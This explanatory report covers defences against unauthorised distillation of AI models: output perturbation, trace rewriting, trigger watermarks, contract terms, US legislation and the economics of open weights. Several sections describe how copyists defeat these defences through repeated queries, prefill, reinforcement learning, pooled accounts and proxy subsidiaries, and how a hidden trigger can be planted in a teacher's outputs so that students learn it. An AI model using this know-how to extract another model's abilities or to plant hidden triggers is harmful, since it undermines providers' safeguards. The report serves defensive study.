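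The method looks effective if the student trains equally on every example. In a test by Allouah and colleagues on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, it reduced the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82% and the student's from about 57% to 34%.

A more selective student then learned from the same collected answers, but gave more weight to those that seemed most useful. Its accuracy was 52%, so most of the protection disappeared without any more requests to the teacher.

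They also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model:

released probability ∝ teacher's probability^(1−γ) × weak model's probability^γ

The larger γ is, the more the weak model influences the answer. If the teacher assigns the correct token a probability of 90% and the weak model assigns it 30%, with one other token taking the rest in each case, a γ of 0.65 lowers the correct token's probability to about 55%.

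| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

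On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the selective student by about five percentage points. PoE did slightly better, and its reasoning was easier to check, but a provider would need 64% more time to generate each answer. Few companies would accept such losses in accuracy or speed across millions of customers for so little protection. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a defence by whether the text remains fluent and usable, as well as whether the answers are correct.

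### How many requests, how many questions and which interface

Libon and colleagues showed that whether antidistillation sampling seems to work depends on what the copyist can do. They describe a copyist by three things:

- the query budget, Q, which is the total number of requests to the teacher;
- the data budget, D, which is the number of different questions available;
- the interface profile, P, including whether the copyist can use prefill.

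Earlier studies mostly assumed that Q equals D, meaning that the copyist asks each question only once. A real copyist with 5,000 good questions can repeat any that get poor answers.

The team kept D at 5,231 questions from GSM8K. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The team focused on defence strengths that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher, since customers would be unlikely to accept less.

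Even with one request per question, simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With at least twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. When the interface also offered prefill, the student's accuracy rose by about five percentage points and, with enough requests, came close to that of an undefended student at every setting tested.

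A provider can't assume that honest customers would use fewer requests than the copyist, because when a defence makes the model wrong more often, customers who need a correct answer will also ask again. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the copyist as many requests as they calculated an honest user would need at each setting. At the stronger settings, this was enough for a nearly complete recovery. A limit strict enough to stop the copyist would also stop customers from correcting the errors the defence caused.

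Reinforcement learning removes most of the remaining protection. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that reduced a small teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student trained on undefended answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless.

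### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can let the model finish and then have another model rewrite its reasoning, instead of altering each token. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes putting each conclusion before the steps that lead to it. A person may find this order easier to read, but a student model that learns to copy it has to state each conclusion before working it out. This is difficult because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

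*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results from using a language model to search for the most damaging rewriting instructions. The best version reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning better. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

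The teacher improved because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. The rewriter was about 17 times the size of the 7-billion-weight teacher. A company defending its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, and running a second large model on every reply would be expensive. A cheaper rewriter might add errors to a frontier model's work.

Ma and colleagues also tested two kinds of student designed to get around the defence. One was trained on paraphrases of the reasoning, and the other was trained with more weight on its most informative steps. Both did even worse than the ordinary student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a defence based on distorted style survived DIPPER, an older paraphrasing program, on GSM8K. These results are more encouraging than those for antidistillation sampling. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting could make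 the reasoning considerably worse for readers, and Ma and colleagues did not test students that were later trained with reinforcement learning.

Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting were designed for models that show their full reasoning, but the leading commercial models don't show theirs. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to apply these methods to their models' reasoning summaries or final answers. Making the summaries worse might be acceptable, since many customers never read them, but worse final answers would damage the main thing customers pay for.

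### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark may help a provider prove that someone copied its model, though it does not prevent the copying. Many text watermarks make a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only the provider knows. The provider can detect distillation with a watermark only if the pattern, or some other mark, passes from the teacher's text into the student's behaviour.

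Ma and colleagues secretly linked a particular trigger to a particular response in 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces, so that a student trained on them would learn the link. They compared this with four earlier methods, running 100 trials for each. The table gives the results when the provider could ask the suspected student 20 questions. The second number in each pair is the false alarm rate, measured on students that had not copied the marked text.

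| Method | Llama, 8 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Secret signal in word probabilities | 6% / 16% | 4% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Favouring certain tokens | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Inserting a message | 100% / 2% | 52% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Ma and colleagues' trigger | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

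The synonym method flagged every copy, but only because it flagged almost every model. The trigger was much more reliable, and it still worked after filtering, paraphrasing and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. All three attempts to remove it also made the student model worse at arithmetic.

The false alarm rate still matters if a provider tests many models. At a 2% rate, a provider that tested 50 models not trained on its outputs would expect to wrongly flag one. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A provider would want far more trials, and preferably several different marks, before making a public accusation.

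In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a habit as the watermark, instructing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question. They then trained 63 small student models from three families under various conditions. Relative to the teacher, transfer of the habit was 88.9% for Gemma, 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen. Students could also acquire the habit when only about a fifth of the training answers contained it.

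Twenty people who tried the marked and unmarked versions rated them almost equally. Many chatbots already ask follow-up questions, so this habit would be weak evidence of copying on its own. Yang and colleagues paraphrased the users' prompts but not the teacher's answers. Someone copying the model could also remove the questions if they noticed them.

A habit of this kind suits a chat product better than an API. In chat, the provider writes the standing instructions and can safely add a question. An API customer may need a single number or a table that other software can read, and an extra question would cause an error. A trigger hidden in a small share of reasoning traces would be easier to use on both interfaces, but only if the provider showed those traces or carried the trigger over into its summaries of them.

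Detection also requires access to the suspected model. This is easy if the model's developer publishes the weights, because the provider can then query the model as often as it likes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that many Chinese models contain watermarks from American ones. Outsiders could therefore check this fairly easily if the government described the watermarks, but publishing that description would help copyists remove them from future training data.

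### What these defences change for chat and API access

Providers can apply most of these defences to either interface.

| Defence | Known use | Where it applies | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised reasoning | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Chat and API | Harder to check how the model reached an answer |
| Paraphrased remarks between actions | Anthropic, on Fable 5 | API, including Amazon Bedrock | Software can't rely on the exact wording |
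| Fabricated tools | Anthropic | Claude Code | Not measured |
| Antidistillation sampling and PoE | Experiments | Either | Less accurate, slower answers |
| Trace rewriting | Experiments | Either, if reasoning is visible | Reasoning may be harder to follow; extra computing |
| Watermarks | Experiments | Either, depending on the mark | Small in the one user study |

A chat interface with summarised reasoning exposes less than a full API, but on the leading models the main remaining difference is the number of requests a user can make. One person typing a question a minute for eight hours a day would need 11 days to ask Libon and colleagues' 5,231 questions once, or 22 days to ask them twice, while a script could do it in an afternoon. Antidistillation sampling would therefore work somewhat better through a chat interface, where retrying is slow, as long as the copyist couldn't automate subscriptions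 or divide the work among many accounts.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence against copyists who use many accounts. Each account gets answers with exactly the same probabilities as before, so an individual customer loses nothing. But the provider coordinates the random choices behind the answers, so answers to different accounts are no longer independent. A copyist who pools them gets less varied data than the same number of independent answers would provide. In tests on mathematics and programming, student models trained on the pooled answers did worse. This is a promising way to hinder copying without making answers worse for customers. It would suit campaigns like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which used almost 25,000 accounts, but nobody has shown that it works on that scale.

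No defence in use prevents a student model from learning from the visible answers. A chat user still receives finished programs, essays and proofs, and Jiang's student model learned to program just as well from code without explanations. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. If the provider leaves out steps to hinder copying, the mathematician doesn't get a usable proof either, and may switch to a competitor that supplies one.

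Better defences could also lead more attackers to try stealing model weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says in its risk report that it expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as other ways of extracting a model's abilities become harder.

Refusing to answer in a narrow field works better, because a rival can't train a model on answers it never receives. Javaheri and colleagues report that Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity requests stopped a rival developer that wanted to use the answers to improve its own model's cyber abilities. Anthropic can refuse such requests because most customers don't need the answers, and it can vet those who do. It can't do the same with ordinary programming, because that is one of the main things its customers buy. Programming was also among the main targets of the Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba campaigns.

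## Contracts and government rules on using model outputs

Besides making its outputs harder to copy, a provider can forbid customers from training rival models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this for both chat and API users, and Google forbids it for users of the Gemini API. These bans give a provider clear grounds for closing an account. They are much weaker against a foreign company that used someone else's account, which is one reason the US government has become involved.

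### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual ChatGPT users, forbids them to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It also forbids them to collect output automatically or share their login. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contains the same bans on competing models and automatic collection.

Businesses and API customers have a separate contract with OpenAI. The May 2025 version also bans training competing models but makes two exceptions. The first lets a customer train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as nobody outside the company gets the model. A shop could use GPT's answers to train a private model that sorts complaints, even if OpenAI sold something similar. The second lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service, but it is becoming less useful as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform.

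Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover individual users of Claude's apps, also forbid using Claude to build competing products.

| | ChatGPT for individuals | OpenAI's API and business products (May 2025) | Anthropic's API and business products |
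|---|---|---|---|
| Training a competing model | Forbidden | Forbidden, with two exceptions | Forbidden |
| Collecting outputs with software | Forbidden | Allowed within usage limits | Allowed |
| Who owns the outputs | The user | The customer | The customer |
| Whether the provider may train on the conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the customer agrees | No |

The main difference between the chat and API terms is therefore that OpenAI forbids automated use under the chat terms and allows it under the API terms. But OpenAI has encouraged subscribers to use their ChatGPT accounts in other companies' coding tools, so automation alone is a poor sign that a subscriber has broken the rules.

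Developers can also struggle to tell which models count as competing. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train tools for summarising, searching or detecting the sentiment of text, but not general chatbots or models for open-ended writing. Yet it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which appears to rule out training a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels. A careful company would ask Anthropic for written permission, but others would probably go ahead without it.

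The damages each company can claim also differ. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude claims for lost profits and cap most liability at the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under the terms as written, a customer who spent $100,000 on Claude in that period and used its answers to build a successful competitor would owe at most $100,000 for breaking the contract, though a court might not apply the cap to fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows the company to claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions, and lifts its liability cap for deliberate misconduct. Both companies can also ask a court to order a customer to stop.

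### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Whether a court would enforce these bans is uncertain. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that their enforceability is questionable, especially where they restrict competition. At the time, developers had suspended accounts for breaking such terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026), a critique from China's Fudan University, found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property.

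Copyright would be the most useful basis for a claim because it binds people who never signed a contract, but US copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. An answer written entirely by GPT or Claude probably has no copyright. Even if it did, OpenAI would not own it, because its terms transfer any rights in the output to the user. Anthropic transfers its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received them, but it would still have to show that those rights existed.

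The lack of copyright may also weaken the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. The judge thought X was trying to create a private form of copyright over posts that belonged to its users. A distiller could use the same argument against a provider that doesn't own its model's answers. The provider could reply that it is restricting the use of an expensive service, rather than the copying of text that anyone can read. The distinction seems reasonable, but no court in the cases described here has applied it to distillation.

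Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights easily qualify, but an answer sent to any paying customer is difficult to call secret. US law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. To claim trade secret protection for outputs, a provider would have to argue that millions of answers, obtained by deception, together reveal something that a few answers don't.

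A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* in 2020. Anyone could get an insurance quote from Compulife's website, but the defendants had used a program to collect millions of them. The court held that taking so much of the underlying database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. Distilling a model is different from copying quotes out of a database, because the student model learns a skill without recovering the teacher's weights. A provider might have a stronger case over hidden reasoning, which it deliberately keeps from customers.

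The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, bans exceeding authorised access, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break this ban merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. A customer with a valid account who trains a rival model has probably broken only the contract. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is easier to accuse of unauthorised access. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes that neither this law nor the federal trade secrets law is likely to be effective against large, coordinated campaigns with state connections.

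US developers also have to be careful what they ask courts to decide, because they have defended their own use of other people's work. In June 2025, a California court hearing a case that authors had brought against Anthropic ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use. It let the claims over pirated copies proceed, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Fudan University treats the accusations against Chinese companies as a double standard. The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic's complaint concerns false accounts and a contract as well as training. The court also distinguished training on material from how it was acquired, which would count against a distiller who obtained the outputs by fraud.

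### Outputs that change hands

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a programmer posts 5,000 Claude Code sessions online, and a company that has never used Claude downloads them to train a coding model. The programmer may have broken Anthropic's terms if they posted the sessions to help a competitor, but the company never agreed to those terms.

Even an existing customer may be free to train on such data. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines output as the response to input from the customer or its users, and excludes responses generated for other people. A business with an OpenAI account could therefore argue that the ban covers its own conversations with GPT but not strangers' conversations it found on a public website. Anthropic's ban likewise concerns what a customer does with its access to Claude. Both companies could rewrite these clauses, but the new terms still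 wouldn't bind people who aren't customers.

If a developer uses a transfer station, the station's operator accepts the terms and the developer does not. To enforce the terms against the developer, a provider would have to prove that the developer controlled the account or that the operator acted on the developer's behalf. Under Anthropic's terms, disputes with customers outside Europe go to arbitration in San Francisco. China has joined the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, so Chinese courts might enforce an award against a Chinese company. But the provider would first have to identify a company that had agreed to arbitrate, and companies that use false identities do so partly to prevent this.

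### Bans by country and by owner

Providers can also refuse customers based on their location or ownership. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from using its services, or offering them to others, outside supported countries. RTÉ reports that people in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, sometimes access it through VPNs.

A rule based on location alone let Chinese companies get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls and acquire US technology. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations, wherever they operate, if they are controlled from places where Anthropic doesn't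 sell its products. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

A Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, even if all its engineers and customers are in Singapore. At 40%, the firm would fall below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Beijing company controlled it in some other way. Anthropic gave distillation as one reason for adopting this rule. It also worried that such firms might have to share data with their governments or help build military applications.

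The rule is easier to apply to API customers than to chat users. A business that wants a large API contract has to name itself, and Anthropic's commercial terms require it to help verify its identity. Its engineers can each buy a chat subscription without mentioning their employer. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began several months after Anthropic introduced the rule, so the rule evidently did not keep out companies willing to lie. It has a greater effect on subsidiaries that would have paid openly for Claude and had no plans to train a model.

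### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4) on adversarial distillation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign distillation campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks, Asia Times reported. Kratsios also accepted in the memorandum that legitimate distillation is essential to AI development, according to Fudan University.

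Kratsios was harsher about models built through unauthorised distillation, writing that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" made this way, as quoted in The Signal's *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). He also argued that their abilities might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could deprive a developer of training data for its next model, but it would not affect a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

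The memorandum created no penalties. The administration promised to tell US companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate and develop defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. In June President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

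OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about the law had limited what the companies shared. The article recommends a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by a law protecting this sharing. A law that protected only the sharing of technical signs of fraud, such as network addresses and shared payment details, would be unlikely to help the companies fix prices or divide up customers.

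### The House bill and possible sanctions

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. A week later, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists the full House vote as pending. In June, Huizenga also submitted a version, as an amendment, to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on.

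As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model.

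Officials could infer the purpose of requests from their volume and timing, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence to identify MiniMax.

The third condition would let private companies decide part of what the government punishes. Training that complies with the provider's terms is not an attack under the bill, but Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, so training that a foreign developer began within the terms in March could become an attack in April. The bill covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those in China. A start-up in Paris that trained a chatbot on Claude's answers would seem to qualify, even if it used its own name and paid full price. The Center for Data Innovation wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage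 legitimate research.

The definition, however, is about querying a model, so a developer who buys finished conversations from a broker might escape it unless officials could show that the developer had directed the collection. The bill does cover foreign businesses that knowingly sell Chinese developers access to accounts, which would include many transfer stations. It exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression.

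The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would then publish a list of them. A committee of agencies would decide within 210 days whether to add certain companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to the organisations on it. The bill as introduced limits this decision to attacks after the first assessment, so it would not require a decision on the campaigns of early 2026. The president could also choose to freeze attackers' assets in the United States.

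If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due on 30 June and the Entity List decision on 30 July. A developer can collect outputs, train on them and release the model in that time, as Moonshot allegedly did with Kimi K3. Sanctions would come too late to stop such a release, though the threat of them might deter later campaigns.

The government can act against distillation under existing law. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended that the government consider using the Entity List and a 2022 law against intellectual property theft. Just Security proposed starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions if distillation continued. In a follow-up, IAPS argued that policy on distillation should also address access to advanced chips. This makes sense because copied answers don't replace the computing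 power that reinforcement learning needs.

Sanctions could also hurt American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. For example, the coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the government froze Moonshot's assets, Cursor could still run the copy it had downloaded, but its lawyers would have to decide whether relying on Moonshot's licence counted as a forbidden transaction. Cloud companies that host Chinese models would face similar questions. Just Security suggests that the government reduce the disruption by issuing licences and giving companies time to wind down their arrangements.

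### China's response

China has threatened to retaliate if Washington tries to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale reported in September. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and said one aim was to prevent misuse. The timing suggests a connection with the American measures, but the proposal alone doesn't amount to the threatened countermeasures.

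The draft treats API access much as Shevlane did in proposing structured access. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or API. For example, a bank in Frankfurt could send requests to a restricted model in Shanghai, but the developer would need a licence to install it in the bank's own data centre.

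The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect weights that people can already download. Later open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in October.

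### Whom the rules restrain

A developer can ignore a contract if it hides behind false accounts, but not if it publishes its methods under its own name. The Stanford team behind Alpaca limited its model to academic research in 2023 partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley think such terms discourage good-faith research and limit competition, and they would rather legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

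*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, applies this complaint to open-weight models. The American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used data from Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. This was legal because the Chinese company Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, but Thinking Machines couldn't have used GPT or Claude in the same way. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, as the US government alleges of later versions, an American developer may lawfully acquire some of Claude's abilities only after a Chinese company has taken them.

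Sequoia somewhat overstates the problem, and it invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from cheaper training data. American developers can also learn from American open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose licence allows this. But a developer that wants to learn from the strongest American models needs permission from a company it may compete with.

Anthropic gives two reasons for restricting the use of Claude's outputs to train competing models. A model trained on those outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't see how people use it. Anthropic also doesn't want to pay for research and computers that help a rival. The commercial reason fits the terms better, because they restrict models that compete with Claude whether or not those models are dangerous. The terms forbid training a harmless general chatbot but may allow a specialised tool that someone could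 use for surveillance. Safety is a better reason for restricting outputs about biology and cyberattacks than for restricting essays and ordinary code.

Sequoia proposes that frontier companies sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights could cover only certain abilities and somewhat older models, exclude the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity work, and require audits and payment by volume. If companies won't sell them voluntarily, the government could make selling them a condition of large federal contracts.

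An API would suit this arrangement better than a chat product, because the provider could meter the outputs and check them against the licence. But once the customer published its model, as Sequoia would allow, anyone, including the Chinese companies that the provider had refused, could download the weights and train on the model's answers. A provider might accept that, at a suitable price, for a model it was about to retire, but it would have much less reason to do so for the model that earns most of its revenue.

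## Whether access controls slow or spur open-weight models

When a company restricts its model, rival developers get fewer outputs to train on, but they also have more reason to build a substitute. The best-studied substitutes are for GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI kept private while selling access through an API. Within two years, other groups had built similar models, partly to give researchers access to the weights.

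### The replication of GPT-3

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities compares nine language models, including GPT-3. Cottier recorded what each one cost, who built it and what its developers published, using public sources and conversations or emails with about 30 experts.

Cottier estimates that computing, the main obstacle, cost a typical project 16 times as much as salaries, and that collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost only about $660,000. Many of the estimates are very rough, with wide ranges.

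| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent less on OPT-175B than OpenAI had on GPT-3, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Other groups had also published useful software and methods by then. The cost of computing and the shortage of experienced engineers did not depend on whether OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an API or a chat window.

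Publicity about GPT-3 helped other developers more than donated computing time or free training software did. That publicity grew sharply once people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, which drew more attention than OpenAI's paper had. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, though it could be anywhere from one to 18 months.

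EleutherAI tried to reproduce GPT-3 but produced only a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computers for free because it wanted to test its new hardware. Meta could afford to train a model as large as GPT-3, and it trained OPT-175B in about 33 days, but it gave the weights only to researchers it approved. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained BLOOM with €3 million of support from French research agencies and let anyone download it.

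All three groups presented their models as a response to restricted access. Meta argued that the restrictions had kept researchers from learning how large models work and from making them less biased and toxic. OpenAI's API evidently did not satisfy these researchers, and a chat product would have satisfied them even less.

Running a model independently could also be cheaper. Cottier estimates that generating 150 million words through OpenAI's API cost $4,000 in 2022, compared with $240 of computing for someone running BLOOM. But that person would have needed the skills of a top computer science graduate and about three months to set it up.

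Restricting GPT-3 delayed open weights of that quality, although it also motivated some of the people who eventually supplied them. If OpenAI had published the weights in 2020, they would have been available to everyone two years earlier, so these projects don't show that the restriction sped up open-weight models overall. The study covers only a few similar models, and Cottier warns that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

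Secrecy probably slowed the spread of frontier models more than the API did. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for nine, and thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly. While a model is secret, rivals have no outputs to copy and don't know that the approach works.

### What a popular chat product reveals

A provider that offers only a chat product may limit copying but still spread its ideas through publicity. This is an inference, since Cottier did not compare the two interfaces. GPT-3 became famous through developers who could build on its API. A free chat product lets investors, officials and rival engineers try the model themselves, so it probably persuades more of them that the technology is worth paying for.

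General publicity of this kind matters less now than it did in 2020, because every large developer already knows that language models are valuable. But news of a specific advance can still help rivals decide what to work on. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it was possible.

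Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some of them using several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals learned a good deal just from seeing that the approach worked. However, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning, which would make R1 weaker evidence of this.

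Opening the API a few weeks after the chat product would not prevent this kind of learning. To prevent it, a provider would have to keep the advance itself secret, and companies that need customers and investors rarely want to do that for long.

### When companies publish their weights

Restrictions on closed models affect the supply of open ones only if somebody is willing to release them. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examines when a profit-seeking company would do so. In data on 86 models, each additional ten points by which a model beat the best existing open model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that it was open. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to release a model openly than other companies with similar models.

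Habibi's economic model explains this as a choice between faster improvement and immediate income. A company has a model of quality q, while the best open alternative has quality q_B. The company uses some computing power, K_A, in its own products. If it publishes the model, outsiders also work on it, using K_out, and the quality in the next period is:

q′ = q + ψK_A + φK_out

Here ψ and φ measure how much inside and outside work improve the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it can sell API access, but only its own work improves the model. Outsiders who choose the open alternative improve that one instead, using K_B:

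q′ = q + ψK_A

q_B′ = q_B + φK_B

For illustration, suppose the company's model starts at 110 and the open one at 100, ψ and φ are both 0.5, the company uses 4 units of computing power, and outsiders use 10.

| The company's choice | Its model next period | The open alternative | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 117 | Nobody uses it | None, since everyone has the model |
| Sell a cheap API that takes most outside users | 112 | 101 | 11 |
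| Sell no API | 112 | 105 | 7 |

The table assumes that outsiders spend 2 of their 10 units on the open alternative when the API is cheap, and all 10 when there is no API. In Habibi's model, a company that expects to stay closed prices its API below the level that would maximise its income that period, because each customer it loses helps the open rival improve. Withdrawing the API is like setting a price nobody will pay. By this reasoning, restricting a model to a chat product spurs open-weight development.

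Habibi leaves out distillation. An API keeps customers away from open models, but its outputs also give the developers of those models training data. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much outside users improve an open model. A bank that runs Kimi privately, for example, may contribute nothing to Moonshot's next version.

Habibi offers some evidence that outside work matters. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose by an estimated 40% to 140% compared with that of other programmers. Some of that rise may have come from the release of GPT-4 three weeks later or from interest in the field that was already growing. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when counting only the days before GPT-4's release.

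A company's size also affects whether it publishes its model. A small company needs the API income, while one that owns most of the products that could use the model gains little from outsiders. Companies between these extremes have the strongest reason to publish. A company far enough ahead to keep its model closed also has a reason to make open development harder, for example by lobbying for regulation. A large company with a small lead gains more from helping open developers than from hindering them.

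Companies have moved both toward and away from open models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later appeared to be moving away from publishing its best ones. Baidu moved toward open release with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success. By Habibi's reasoning, Moonshot and Z.AI would also have less reason to publish their models if they overtook the American companies.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a business learns about the model it builds on, which gives it a reason to stay with the same supplier. The supplier finds it harder to keep the customer if that knowledge is just as useful with another model. A provider that withholds its API for a year could therefore lose customers for much longer than a year, though it would probably lose none by withholding it for a day.

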